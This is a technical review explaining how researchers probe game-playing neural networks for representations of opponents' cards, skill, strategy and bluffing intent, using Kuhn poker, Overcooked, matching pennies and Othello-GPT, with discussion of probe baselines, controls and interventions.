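# Finding What Game-Playing Networks Represent About Other Players' Intentions

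## What it means for a network to represent another player's intentions

Kuhn poker is about the smallest card game in which a player can bluff. Two players each receive one card from a deck of three, numbered 1 to 3. There is one round of betting, and if nobody folds, the higher card wins the pot. Suppose a neural network holds the 2 and the other player bets. The other player either has the 3 and cannot lose, or has the 1 and is bluffing, which means betting on a losing card in the hope that the network will fold. The network must call the bet or give up the pot. As it uses its card and the bets to decide, it may compute something that represents "this player is bluffing". Or it may call some fixed share of bets because that worked well in training, without representing whether the other player is bluffing.

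Researchers have looked for information about other players' intentions in networks that play chess, poker, the video game Dota 2 and Diplomacy, a board game of negotiated alliances. More recently they have looked in large language models (LLMs), which produce text and can play a game described in a prompt. Games suit this search because the right answer is on record. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) point out that a game specifies its hidden variables exactly, whereas open-ended claims in ordinary language often lack reliable ground truth. Researchers hope that a method that can find a bluff in a card game might also find deception in a language model doing other work.

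### Five variables

How likely is the bluff? Suppose the other player always bets with the 3 and bets with the 1 one time in three. Before the bet the two cards are equally likely, so after it

P(1 | bet) = (1/2 × 1/3) / (1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/4.

The result, 1/4 for the 1 and 3/4 for the 3, is a belief state, which is a probability distribution over what is hidden, given everything observed so far. The calculation uses the cards the other player might hold and how they bet with each, neither of which is an intention.

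Research tends to use the term "opponent model" for any information inside an agent about another player. *A Survey on Opponent Modeling in Adversarial Domains* (Nashed and Zilberstein, 2022) defines opponent modelling as predicting the behaviour of agents whose internal states may be partly hidden. This definition covers both a forecast of where a robot footballer will be one time step from now and a forecast of whether its team will turn defensive in the second half.

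Five variables need to be kept separate when discussing another player's intentions. The first is a lasting trait, such as skill, which a player carries from hand to hand. The second is hidden information, which here is the player's card. The third is general strategy, the rule that sets how often the player bets with each card. The fourth is the next move or plan, which in versions of the game with several betting rounds is whether the player will bet again. The fifth is intent to deceive, the aim of gaining an advantage by making the network falsely believe that the card is the 3.

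Only some of these are intentions in the strict sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intention* (2009) distinguishes intention for the future, the intention with which someone acts, and intentional action. A plan to bet again next round is an intention for the future, and intent to deceive is an intention with which the player bets. Skill, cards and strategy are evidence from which an observer might infer either. The next move is a borderline case. On the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, which the encyclopedia draws on, intending involves commitment. A player who will toss a coin to choose the next move has not committed to a move, although an observer can state the odds. A network that forecasts moves therefore has evidence about intentions, but it represents a plan only if the forecast tracks something the player has already decided.

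*Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing methods encode an opponent's "intent" from information the designer picks beforehand, such as the next action or a future state of the game. Its experiments show that no such choice captures intent in every task.

Deceptive intent is the hardest of the five to label. When the network holds the 2 and faces a bet, the other player is bluffing in exactly the hands where they have the 1, so a detector for one also detects the other. The two differ if a player misreads the 1 as a 3 and bets in good faith, because that player holds the same card, makes the same bet and misleads the opponent without intending to.

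*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for distinguishing intended outcomes from side effects. An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys Alice's car as well. He would have left the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the payout. He would still have burned it down if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so destroying the car was a side effect.

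In the card game, if checking (declining to bet) were certain to make the network fold, the bluffer would do just as well to check. By this test, the bluffer therefore intends the fold. Ward and colleagues also count the necessary steps towards a goal as intended, so the bluffer also intends the false belief that produces the fold. The player who misread the card wants a call, because a call would mean more money, and doesn't need the network to believe anything false. This definition is attractive because researchers can test it on behaviour, by changing what an action guarantees and seeing whether the agent adapts. However, the behavioural version matches the version based on the agent's own beliefs and goals only if the agent is "robustly optimal", which roughly means that it keeps choosing well when circumstances change, and many trained networks do not.

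### The other player, the network itself, and the player it imitates

Activity that differs between bluffs and honest bets may represent the network's own plan to call rather than the other player's bluff. A network that plays well calls more often when a bluff is likely, so the two are correlated, and a researcher looking for a representation of the bluff can easily find the plan to call instead. They can be separated only in hands where one varies and the other does not. For instance, a network holding the 3 should call every bet, whether or not it is a bluff.

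Self-play, in which an agent trains against current or past copies of itself, makes the two even harder to separate. The opponent's strategy is then roughly the agent's own, so the agent could predict the opponent's move with the same computation it uses to choose its own, applied from the opponent's position. Some designers exploit this. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method by Raileanu and colleagues in which the learner uses its own current policy to infer other agents' goals.

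A network trained on records of human games predicts the move that the player whose turn it is would make, and information about that player's strength improves the prediction. Skill information inside the network may therefore describe the player it is imitating, not an opponent. Similarly, when a language model writes the lines of a lying character, something inside it may represent that the character is lying. That representation is not a model of an adversary, and further argument would be needed to show that it is the model's own plan to deceive anyone.

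### Models built on purpose and models that arise unasked

One way to be sure that a network models other agents is to build it to do so. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network called the ToMnet to predict other agents' behaviour from observations of them. It is named after theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and use these to predict what they will do. The ToMnet has three parts. A character net condenses an agent's past episodes into a vector, and a mental state net does the same for the current episode so far. A prediction net uses both vectors and the current state of the world to predict the agent's next action, the object it will end up taking and the squares it will visit.

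The world was an 11-by-11 grid with walls and coloured objects. In one experiment, the ToMnet learned from 120 trained agents and was then tested on 120 new ones. Some agents were blind, some could see but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. When the researchers limited how much information the character vector could carry, it separated the agents by type and by preferred object. It also separated the memoryless agents into two groups that the researchers had not known about, one that followed walls by a right-hand rule and one that used a left-hand rule.

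The best-known experiment adapted the Sally-Anne test from child psychology, in which a child sees an object moved while its owner is away and must say where the owner believes it is. In the grid version, an agent saw its preferred object, then walked off to reach a subgoal, from where it might or might not see the objects swap places. The ToMnet, which saw everything, successfully allowed for the agent acting on an out-of-date picture of the grid, as it had to do to predict well. Rabinowitz and colleagues distinguish this from imitation because the observer may know more than the agent it watches and need not be able to carry out the behaviour itself. Several successors followed. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes one of them, ToMnet+, which infers social ties from how agents interact.

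The ToMnet was trained only to model other agents, so there is no need to search it for such a model. It is harder to study a network that was trained only to win, or to predict text, and may have formed a model of other agents along the way. Mon-Williams and colleagues studied agents with a simple recurrent memory in Overcooked-AI, a cooperative kitchen game, and rewarded them only for the soup their team delivered. The agents' partners differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve, which is a trait rather than an intention. Information about those speeds still built up in the agents' memory over an episode, most clearly when an agent could decide which job its partner did.

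### Tools for looking inside

A network's activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, most information passes between layers through the residual stream, a vector that each layer reads from and adds to.

A probe is a small classifier or regression that learns to predict a chosen variable from a network's activations while the network stays fixed. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), probes predict the state of an Othello board from the activations of a network that receives only the list of moves. A linear probe makes its prediction from a single weighted sum of the activations. Sobotka and colleagues justify using linear probes by arguing that every component reading the residual stream first applies a linear map to it, so the network's next step can also access whatever a linear probe recovers.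 They call the recovered estimate an "internal belief", but say explicitly that the phrase does not imply that the model uses it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not need labels. It rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and the researcher then works out what each feature responds to.

Two further tools change the activations. Activation patching replaces activations from one run with those from another to see whether the output changes. Steering adds a vector to the activations to push behaviour in a chosen direction.

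### Three grades of evidence

The weakest claim is that a variable can be decoded, meaning that a probe predicts it better than chance. Sobotka and colleagues showed this in an enlarged Kuhn poker with three players and twenty cards. Linear probes on three language models recovered an opponent's card more accurately than either random guessing or always naming the most common answer. Decoding is easy to achieve, however. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews studies in which probes extracted a good deal of information from networks with randomised weights, and others in which a flexible probe memorised its training data. In Belinkov's work with Ravichander and Hovy, a probe could recover a property even from a model whose training had made that property useless.

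A stronger claim is that the variable can be decoded better from the activations than from the input alone. The comparison needs care, because a network computes its activations *h* from its input *x*, and processing cannot create information about a hidden variable *z*:

I(h; z) ≤ I(x; z),

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A probe can beat an input-only baseline, a predictor that gets the network's input but not its activations, only because the network has put the information into a form that a simple readout can reach. The baseline should therefore be the same kind of predictor as the probe, and for a network with memory it should receive the whole history of play. Sobotka and colleagues ran such a baseline for repeated games in which each player chooses between two actions. It came close to the probe on the opponent's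 strategy, which is little more than a count of past actions, and stayed near chance on the opponent's type, which takes real inference. The same probing method thus gave weak evidence about one variable and good evidence about another.

The strongest claim is that changing the variable inside the network changes behaviour as predicted. Probes cannot establish this. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) studied a network that judges how sentences relate. Its probes found the relevant information in nearly every location tested, but its interventions found far fewer places where that information affected the network's output.

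Changing a representation should change the network's play in the way its supposed meaning predicts. Pushing a supposed "bluff" direction upwards should make the network call more often when it holds the 2. It should make no difference with the 3, which always wins, or with the 1, which always loses. If calls go up with every card, the direction represents the network's own plan to call. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, makes the general point with a map of Toronto. Someone who can only soak up spilled milk with the map is not using the information it carries about streets.

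A representation must also be able to be wrong. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists this condition alongside information and use. For example, a network holding the 2 might call and lose because its activations indicated a bluff when the other player had the 3. Hands like this are valuable because calling is the right action given the network's estimate but not given the true card.

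Many findings don't reach the causal grade, or reach it only weakly. When Sobotka and colleagues steered their models towards a different belief about the opponent's strategy in the repeated games, behaviour moved closer to the predicted pattern in about 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. When they steered one of the models, gpt-oss 20B, towards believing that a poker opponent held a higher card, the result was close to chance. They leave open the possibility that the models hold an accurate belief but act on it badly, or that the decision depends on a richer representation that includes more than the probe's direction.

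How much this matters depends on the purpose. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort scientific uses of the word "representation" into a similar series: states that carry information, states that carry it in usable form, and states that the system actually uses. They decline to rank these levels. They note that a brain-computer interface needs signals it can decode, whether or not the brain currently acts on them. Similarly, a monitor that flags bluffs can work on decoding alone, if it stays accurate with new players and in new situations. But a researcher has to intervene on the network to establish that it called *because* it took the bet for a bluff.

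## Choosing a game in which the other player has to be modelled

A search for an opponent model may find nothing because the network never needed one. Training by reward reinforces behaviour that raises the score, and in some games information about the other player cannot raise it. A researcher therefore has to first choose the game and the players the network will meet during training.

### Equilibrium play and hidden cards

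In rock-paper-scissors, score a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. Suppose the opponent throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The average earnings per round are then

- rock: 1/4 − 1/4 = 0
- paper: 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4
- scissors: 1/4 − 1/2 = −1/4.

A player who throws rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each earns 0 on average against any opponent, because whatever the opponent throws beats one option, loses to another and ties with the third. The player therefore gains nothing by finding out whether the opponent is a beginner, an expert or a machine that always throws rock. This even mix is the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning that when both players use it, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. *Networks of Influence Diagrams* (2014) reports that equilibrium players ranked in the middle in repeated play, since they broke even with everyone.

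Identifying the opponent helps only if the player is willing to leave the equilibrium. In the example above, throwing paper every time earns 1/4 a round. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) describes an extreme case in which the opponent has thrown rock a thousand times in a row, and anyone would lean towards paper. But if that opponent switches to scissors, the paper player loses every round. *StratFormer* (2026) measures this risk as exploitability, which is how much more than the equilibrium payoff an opponent could gain by countering a strategy perfectly. It is 0 for the even mix and 1 per round for constant paper. Training that drives exploitability towards zero also removes the reason to tell opponents apart.

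Hidden cards are different, because even an equilibrium player has to allow for them. In Kuhn poker each player usually puts one chip in the pot at the start and can bet one more. A network that holds the 2 and faces a bet loses 1 chip if it folds. If it calls, it wins 2 when the bet is a bluff and loses 2 when it isn't, so with probability *p* of a bluff it earns on average

2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 2.

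Calling is better than folding when *p* is above 1/4. The player who bluffed one time in three when holding the 1 produced a *p* of exactly 1/4. At this bluffing rate, which is the equilibrium rate, calling and folding have the same expected value for the network. Against a player who always bets with the 1, *p* rises to 1/2, and calling breaks even on average while folding loses a chip.

At equilibrium, *p* depends on the network's own card and the betting in the current hand. The other player's strategy is fixed, so the belief state resets with each deal and the network doesn't need to identify the opponent. In a game this small, the network could also memorise a calling rate for each card instead of computing a belief. With a full deck and several rounds of betting, there are too many situations to memorise, so estimating the hidden cards becomes a useful intermediate step. Self-play in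 poker therefore rewards representing the opponent's cards much more than representing their skill or style.

This argument holds for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Other games can have several equilibria, and a player who follows one has no guarantee if the other players are following a different equilibrium. In a cooperative game or Diplomacy, an agent usually has to find out what the other players are doing.

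The need to model the other player can still be smaller than it looks. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) trained agents with and without memory on 37 cooperative scenarios. Memory reliably improved the score in only 16, but in all 37 the history of play carried some information about the agents' actions that their current observations did not. A probe for past events might well have succeeded in the other 21 scenarios too, even though memory brought no reliable gain there.

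Tessera and colleagues also measured whether one agent's private history helps to predict its teammate's next action once the teammate's own history is known. In standard Overcooked, where both cooks see the whole kitchen, it helped in one of five layouts. In a second version that hides information from teammates, it helped in nine of eleven. Memory did not raise scores in either version. It also gave no reliable gain in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Since Hanabi involves hidden information, this result may be due more to the two training methods used than to the game.

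### Cooking with unfamiliar partners

Agents in these benchmarks learn alongside the same teammates throughout, and can settle into habits that suit those teammates. Mon-Williams and colleagues changed Overcooked in two ways. They varied the partner from episode to episode, so the agent had more to learn about its partner. They also gave the agent an action that set whether the partner prepared ingredients or served soup, so it had more use for what it learned.

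Each partner had a waiting time between actions for each job. These times were 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 steps in training and 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10 steps in testing. The agent could not see them and had to infer them from what happened in the kitchen. The agent's own waiting time was always 2 steps. When the researchers made the agent faster, it settled on a way of playing that ignored the partner, and when they made it slower, it struggled to learn at all. A small change to the game can evidently remove the incentive to model a partner.

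There were three comparison agents. One had no memory, and another had memory but trained with only one partner. The third trained with the full range of partners but could not direct them, so its partner switched jobs halfway through to reveal its speed at each. Across five kitchen layouts, the main agent delivered more soup than the memoryless and single-partner agents. It was also better at keeping partners on the job they did faster.

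The researchers then recorded the memory of the three recurrent agents as they worked with 46 partners in the five layouts, with 20 random starts for each combination. They averaged the memory state from the start of the episode up to a given moment and trained linear probes to predict the partner's speed at each job. At the start, the probes did no better than one trained on random numbers. Accuracy, which the paper reports only as curves, rose over the episode for all three agents and ended highest for the main agent and lowest for the one that could not direct its partner. So an agent that had trained with every kind of partner but could not direct them held less information about their speeds than an agent that had trained with only one kind.

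This is good evidence that influence over a partner matters, but it is only about decoding and lacks an input-only baseline. The researchers also split the data by random start, training the probe on 16 of every 20 starts and testing it on the other 4, so every partner in the test data also appeared in the training data. They kept only the best of five training runs for each layout, so it is unclear how reliably the result appears.

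The comparison between agents has another problem. Once the main agent finds that its partner serves quickly, it sets the partner to serving, and its memory may retain that instruction. A probe could then predict the partner's speed from the instruction. The agent without control gives no instructions, so this may explain part of the gap between the two agents. To choose well, the main agent must have learned something about the partner's speed at some point, but its memory may keep only the instruction. Comparing episodes in which the partners differ in speed but the instruction is the same would help to show whether the memory also holds the partner's speed.

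Two more experiments tested how the agents adapt. In the first, the partner changed halfway through a 600-step episode, from one who was fast at preparing and slow at serving to one with the opposite strengths. The agent had trained with such changes, at unpredictable times, in about half its episodes. In all three layouts tested, soup production recovered after the switch and the agent moved the new partner mostly to serving. Its memory states moved towards those from episodes spent entirely with the second kind of partner, which shows that early observations don't fix the memory for the whole episode.

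The second experiment used "blind" agents, which received only their own position, their orientation and whatever they were holding. Their partners all prepared ingredients but acted randomly to different degrees. Blind agents that had memory and had trained with varied partners averaged 9.43 soups delivered per episode, compared with 5.8 for those trained with one partner and 1.08 for agents without memory. The first group could apparently adapt to a partner's competence through its effects on their own work, though soup counts alone don't show what these agents represented.

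Unlike these experiments, a small grid-world project, *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, altered an agent's memory directly to see whether its behaviour changed. Two agents had private goals at the ends of three corridors and lost points if they collided. A probe on one agent's memory predicted which corridor its partner would take. Its F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy, where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.344 at the start, about chance, to 0.903 by the fifth step, though by then the partner's position may have revealed its destination. When the experimenter added the probe's direction to the memory, the agent's next action shifted slightly, but its longer course did not change. The two agents shared one set of weights, and the experimenter warns that the decoded goal may be a product of that sharing. The partner's plan was easy to decode, but there is no good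 evidence that the agent used it in the form the probe found.

### Opponents with different strategies

Varied opponents can give a network a reason to model the other player, even in a game much like rock-paper-scissors. *Representational Geometry of Social Inference and Generalization in a Competitive Game*, a 2022 workshop paper by Ostrow, Yang and Seo, trained a recurrent network on matching pennies. Each player picks one of two options, and one player wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. The network faced 310 programmed opponents of three types. Some repeated a fixed pattern, some chose according to a formula based on recent choices and results, and some looked for biases in the network's play and exploited them. The opponent changed every 150 rounds without warning, and the network received only its own last choice and whether it had won.

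A linear classifier could identify the type of opponent from the network's activations with 95% accuracy after 20 rounds and 100% after 50. The classifier still worked after the network had played others for 450 rounds. Ostrow and colleagues then moved the activations from the region for one type of opponent to the region for another, along directions that did not directly affect the choice of penny. The network's winnings fell to chance level, which is causal evidence that the region matters for play. A more demanding test would check whether the network began to play as if it faced the second type of opponent, since disrupting the activations by moving them in an unrelated direction might also ruin its play.

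They then tested 193 opponents of five types that the network had never played. For 129 of them, the network's average state was close to its state for some familiar opponent. For another 42, it was far from any familiar match and tended to lie at the edges of the region that familiar opponents occupied. But the ten dimensions that captured 95% of the variation for familiar opponents also captured about 92% for the new ones, so the network seems to have placed new opponents within a space it had already learned. A probe's confident reading of "pattern player" for an unfamiliar opponent may therefore only mean that a pattern player is the closest match among the opponents the network had already played.

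A variety of opponents is of little use if the agent is told which one it faces. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better in any one round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Their agents spent half their episodes with another learning agent and half with simple programmed players whose rules varied at random. The agents were not told which opponent they faced and had to work out its strategy from up to 100 rounds of play. These agents learned to cooperate. Agents that were told the opponent's identity at the start, or that trained only against another learner, ended up defecting against each other.

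Weis and colleagues attribute this to the agents adapting during an episode. An opponent can put pressure on an agent that adapts to it, and when both agents adapt, the pressure pushes them towards cooperation. In a separate test, an agent trained only against the programmed players converged on the best reply to particular strategies within a single episode. This evidence is behavioural, but it suggests looking for a representation of strategy in agents that have to infer their opponent's strategy and can benefit from doing so.

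### A network that cannot reason about its opponent

Networks that predict human play pose a different problem, because it is hard to tell from their accuracy whether they reason about opponents. GameNet, which Hartford, Wright and Leyton-Brown introduced in 2016, predicts what people choose in one-off games where two players move at the same time. One part is a neural network meant to describe "level-0" players, who don't base their choice on a belief about the opponent. Further layers add players who reply to level-0 players, then players who reply to those, and so on. GameNet predicted best without the further layers. Either people don't reason about their opponents in these games, or the level-0 network was already doing that reasoning.

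d'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2026), in *ElementaryNet*, proved that it could. Consider this game, in which each cell gives the row player's payoff and then the column player's:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 4, 0 | 0, 4 |
| Bottom | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A row player who aims for the highest payoff picks Top, hoping for 4. But the column player does better with Right in either row, and a row player who anticipates this picks Bottom, to get 2 rather than 0. GameNet's level-0 network can also arrive at Bottom. It finds the column player's highest payoff in each column, 1 and 4, and selects Right, the column with the 4. It then blanks out the row player's payoffs in the other column, which leaves 0 for Top and 2 for Bottom, and converts these into probabilities, giving Bottom *e*²/(*e*⁰ + *e*²), or about 88%. d'Eon and colleagues wrote out weights for a three-layer network that performs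 this calculation.

Their alternative, ElementaryNet, compresses the two payoffs *x* and *y* of each outcome into a single number before the rest of the network receives them:

φ(*x*, *y*) = θ₁*x* + θ₂*y*.

If both weights are 1, every cell in the table becomes 4 and nothing distinguishes Top from Bottom. If the weights are 1 and 0, the network keeps the row player's payoffs but has no information about the column player's preference for Right. To reason strategically, a player needs the opponent's payoffs to predict the opponent's move and its own payoffs to choose a reply. d'Eon and colleagues prove that ElementaryNet cannot represent even a noisy best reply to an opponent model that reliably picks a clearly superior action. The result holds when the network averages predictions from several such compressions.

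The proof covers games with payoffs of any size, which makes it slightly weaker in practice than it sounds. If all payoffs were whole numbers from 0 to 9, the compression *x* + *y*/10 would preserve both of them, as the digits on either side of the decimal point, and a sufficiently flexible network could in principle recover them. The experiments suggest that the network did not learn to do this. On 26,553 human choices in 366 games, ElementaryNet alone predicted worse than a simple baseline that assumes level-0 players choose at random and adds some players who reason about others. With a similar layer of strategic reasoning on top, it matched the best version of GameNet.

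In an earlier version of the work, D'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025) also ran GameNet's level-0 network without strategic layers. This network did about as well as a simple model with strategic reasoning built in, while ElementaryNet did far worse. Predicting these choices well therefore seems to take some reasoning about opponents, even though the fitted models put more than 70% of players at level 0.

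A network like this can serve as a control in a probing study. If a probe can predict the opponent's likely move from an ordinary network's activations, the researcher can train a restricted network on the same task and probe it too. If the second probe does as well as the first, the first result is no evidence of strategic reasoning. If the restricted network also performs the task as well as the ordinary one, the task never required such reasoning. The memoryless agent in Overcooked had a similar role, but removing memory takes away much besides partner modelling. ElementaryNet's restriction targets one ability, and adding a strategic layer restores the lost accuracy. So far the guarantee covers only one-off two-player games. Extending it to games with hidden information or several moves would need a new definition of non-strategic play.

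### What each kind of training rewards

A network trained to imitate human moves can predict them better if it represents whatever affects them, so chess networks of this kind are a natural place to look for representations of player skill. Such a network needs to anticipate the opponent only as far as the player it imitates does.

The effect of general language training is harder to predict, though behaviour offers some clues. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026), language models played 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 bots with exploitable habits. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did against the bots that followed fixed rules, although neither the models nor the people did much better than chance against the most complex of these.

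Wang and colleagues then searched for short programs that predicted each player's throws. The program for humans counted how often the opponent had made each throw. The programs for the two Gemini models kept a separate count for each previous throw, and the one for GPT 5.1 used an even larger table. These programs are hypotheses that fit the players' behaviour, and the researchers leave it to future probing to test whether the models compute anything similar. The models' behaviour also can't be attributed to language training alone, because developers also train such models by reinforcement on reasoning tasks.

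The table below shows the incentives each kind of training creates. A network may also carry information that its training gave it no incentive to represent, as the cook trained with a single partner did.

| Training | Lasting trait | Hidden information | General strategy | Next move or plan | Intent to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play in a two-player zero-sum game | Little, as the opponent is a copy | Yes, if the game hides anything | Little, as the weights can absorb a single strategy | Yes, if the best move depends on the reply | Little beyond the equilibrium rate of bluffing |
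| Varied partners or opponents | Yes, if it changes the best reply | Yes, if the game hides anything | Yes, if the agent has to infer it | Yes, if the agent must coordinate or counter | Only if some players deceive more than others and spotting them pays |
| Imitation of humans | Yes, for the player it imitates | As far as human moves reflect guesses about it | Yes, for the player it imitates | Yes, as the imitated player's move is the training target | Yes, if the records include bluffs or false promises |
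| General language training | Yes, for writers and characters | Yes, in text where people know different things | Some, in text that follows repeated dealings | Yes, for speakers and characters | Yes, in text about people who lie |

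## Labelling, probing and intervening, worked through on Othello

Othello is a good game for learning the method because a short program can work out the right answer for every position. It has no hidden information, so it can't test whether a network represents an opponent's cards or plans. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one enemy disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show who owns which square.

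In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on such lists, solely to predict the next move. It has eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers. The main version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of positions, compared with 93.29% for the same network before training. To check that it had not just memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without the quarter of games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's error rate was only 0.02%.

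### Labels, activations and probes

The labels come from a program that replays each game and records whether each of the 64 squares is black, white or empty after every move. In poker, the equivalent is a log of the cards dealt. Small labelling errors are easy to make. An Othello player with no legal move misses a turn, which the move list does not mark. Counting moves would then give the wrong player to move, so Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, take the player to move from the replayed game. In chess notation, there is no correct board partway through a move such as "Nf3", so Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, read their network's activations only at the full stop before each white move.

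The researcher next runs the games through the network and saves the residual stream after each layer at each move. This gives a large set of vectors *x*, each with 64 labels. For each layer and square, a linear probe has one set of weights *w* per class *k* (black, white or empty) and converts three weighted sums into probabilities:

p(*k* | *x*) = exp(*w*ₖ · *x*) / Σⱼ exp(*w*ⱼ · *x*),

or softmax(*Wx*) for short. Training adjusts *W* to give the correct class a high probability. A nonlinear probe inserts a layer of its own, softmax(*W*₁ ReLU(*W*₂*x*)), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training a separate probe at each layer shows where in the network the variable becomes readable.

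### From black and white to "mine" and "yours"

Li and colleagues found that linear probes misclassified 20.4% of squares even at the best layer, not much better than the 26.7% for linear probes on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes had an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with more than 25% on the untrained network. The researchers concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board in a nonlinear form.

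A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the network and changed the labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the other player. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with 75% for black and white. Even 75% was poor, because about 46% of squares are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would score about 73%.

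Some arithmetic explains the difference. Let *m* be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let *t* be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The colour of a disc is then *m* × *t*, with 1 for black and −1 for white. If the activations carry *m* and *t* in separate directions, a linear probe can read either one, but no weighted sum of the two has the right sign in all four cases. For example, a probe that treats "mine" as "black" is right on black's turns and wrong on white's. The nonlinear probe could combine *m* and *t*, so part of the colour computation happened in the probe.

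A probe can thus miss a representation because its label is framed wrongly. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions". In a poker study, the label "player 1 is bluffing" has the same defect as "black" in Othello if the network represents "my opponent is bluffing", because the network is sometimes choosing player 1's move. Before concluding that a variable is absent, a researcher should try labels relative to the player to move, or train separate probes for each side's turns.

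The relative code suits Othello because a legal move traps "your" discs between "my" discs whichever colour is moving, so the network needs one rule instead of two. Karvonen and colleagues found the same framing in chess, with features for "my king is pinned" rather than "the white king is pinned". Board representations also appear in other architectures. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and report that all of them learned the board layout.

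Encoding discs as "mine" or "yours" gives the network a point of view from which it could represent an opponent, but "yours" describes only who owns a disc, not what the opponent is thinking. The players in the training games picked legal moves at random, so they had no skill, strategy or plan for the network to represent. "Mine" also refers to a different player's discs each turn, because the network predicts both sides' moves.

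Li and colleagues trained another version on about 112,000 championship games, whose players were trying to win. This version would be a better one to search for plans, but they probed it only for the board, and nonlinear probes still misclassified 9.4% of squares at the best layer. Cao and colleagues cite a finding by Vafa and others that a championship-trained network can accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board.

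### Controls

A network with random weights still preserves some information about its input, and probing an untrained copy measures how much of it a probe can recover. On an untrained copy of Karvonen and colleagues' chess network, a linear probe for whether the player may still castle had an F1 score of 0.89, because castling appears in the move list as a distinctive string of characters. A probe for whether the player was in check scored 0. Both probes scored 1.00 on the trained network, which is good evidence that training produced a representation of check but weak evidence that it produced one of castling rights.

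An untrained network is a weak baseline because nobody chose its features to be useful. A baseline that uses only the input can be much stronger. Garg (2026) built one for Othello in *How High Is 0.6?*. It used who had placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but did not compute which discs changed colour. It correctly classified 80% of squares as black, white or empty, and a linear version of it reached 76%. A linear probe on Othello-GPT's activations reached 74%. When the labels "mine" and "yours" replaced black and white, the baseline reached 81% and the linear probe 98.6%.

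Garg calls the baseline's score the floor and the best score anyone could get from the full input the ceiling. The useful quantity is how much of the gap between them the probe recovers:

*U* = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

In Othello the ceiling is 100%, because the moves determine the board, and the "mine/yours" probe recovers 92% of the gap between floor and ceiling. The share recovered depends on the baseline. If the baseline receives only the move number and the square's location, the floor drops to 62% and the black/white linear probe appears to recover a third of the gap. Garg therefore recommends choosing the baseline before looking at the probe's score, and reporting several baselines, from simple to rich, when no choice is obvious.

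Researchers can use random labels to detect a probe that has learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed a language model for parts of speech. They then gave each word a random part of speech, fixed wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about the language model. A researcher studying opponents could give each one a random label that stays fixed across games. If a probe learns these labels, it can recognise individual opponents, and it may be doing the same when it appears to detect their skill.

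How a researcher shuffles labels should depend on the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict success from a language model's states during a chain of reasoning. A probe could predict success from position in the chain alone, so the control shuffles labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control. In a game, a researcher can shuffle labels only among board positions with the same move number.

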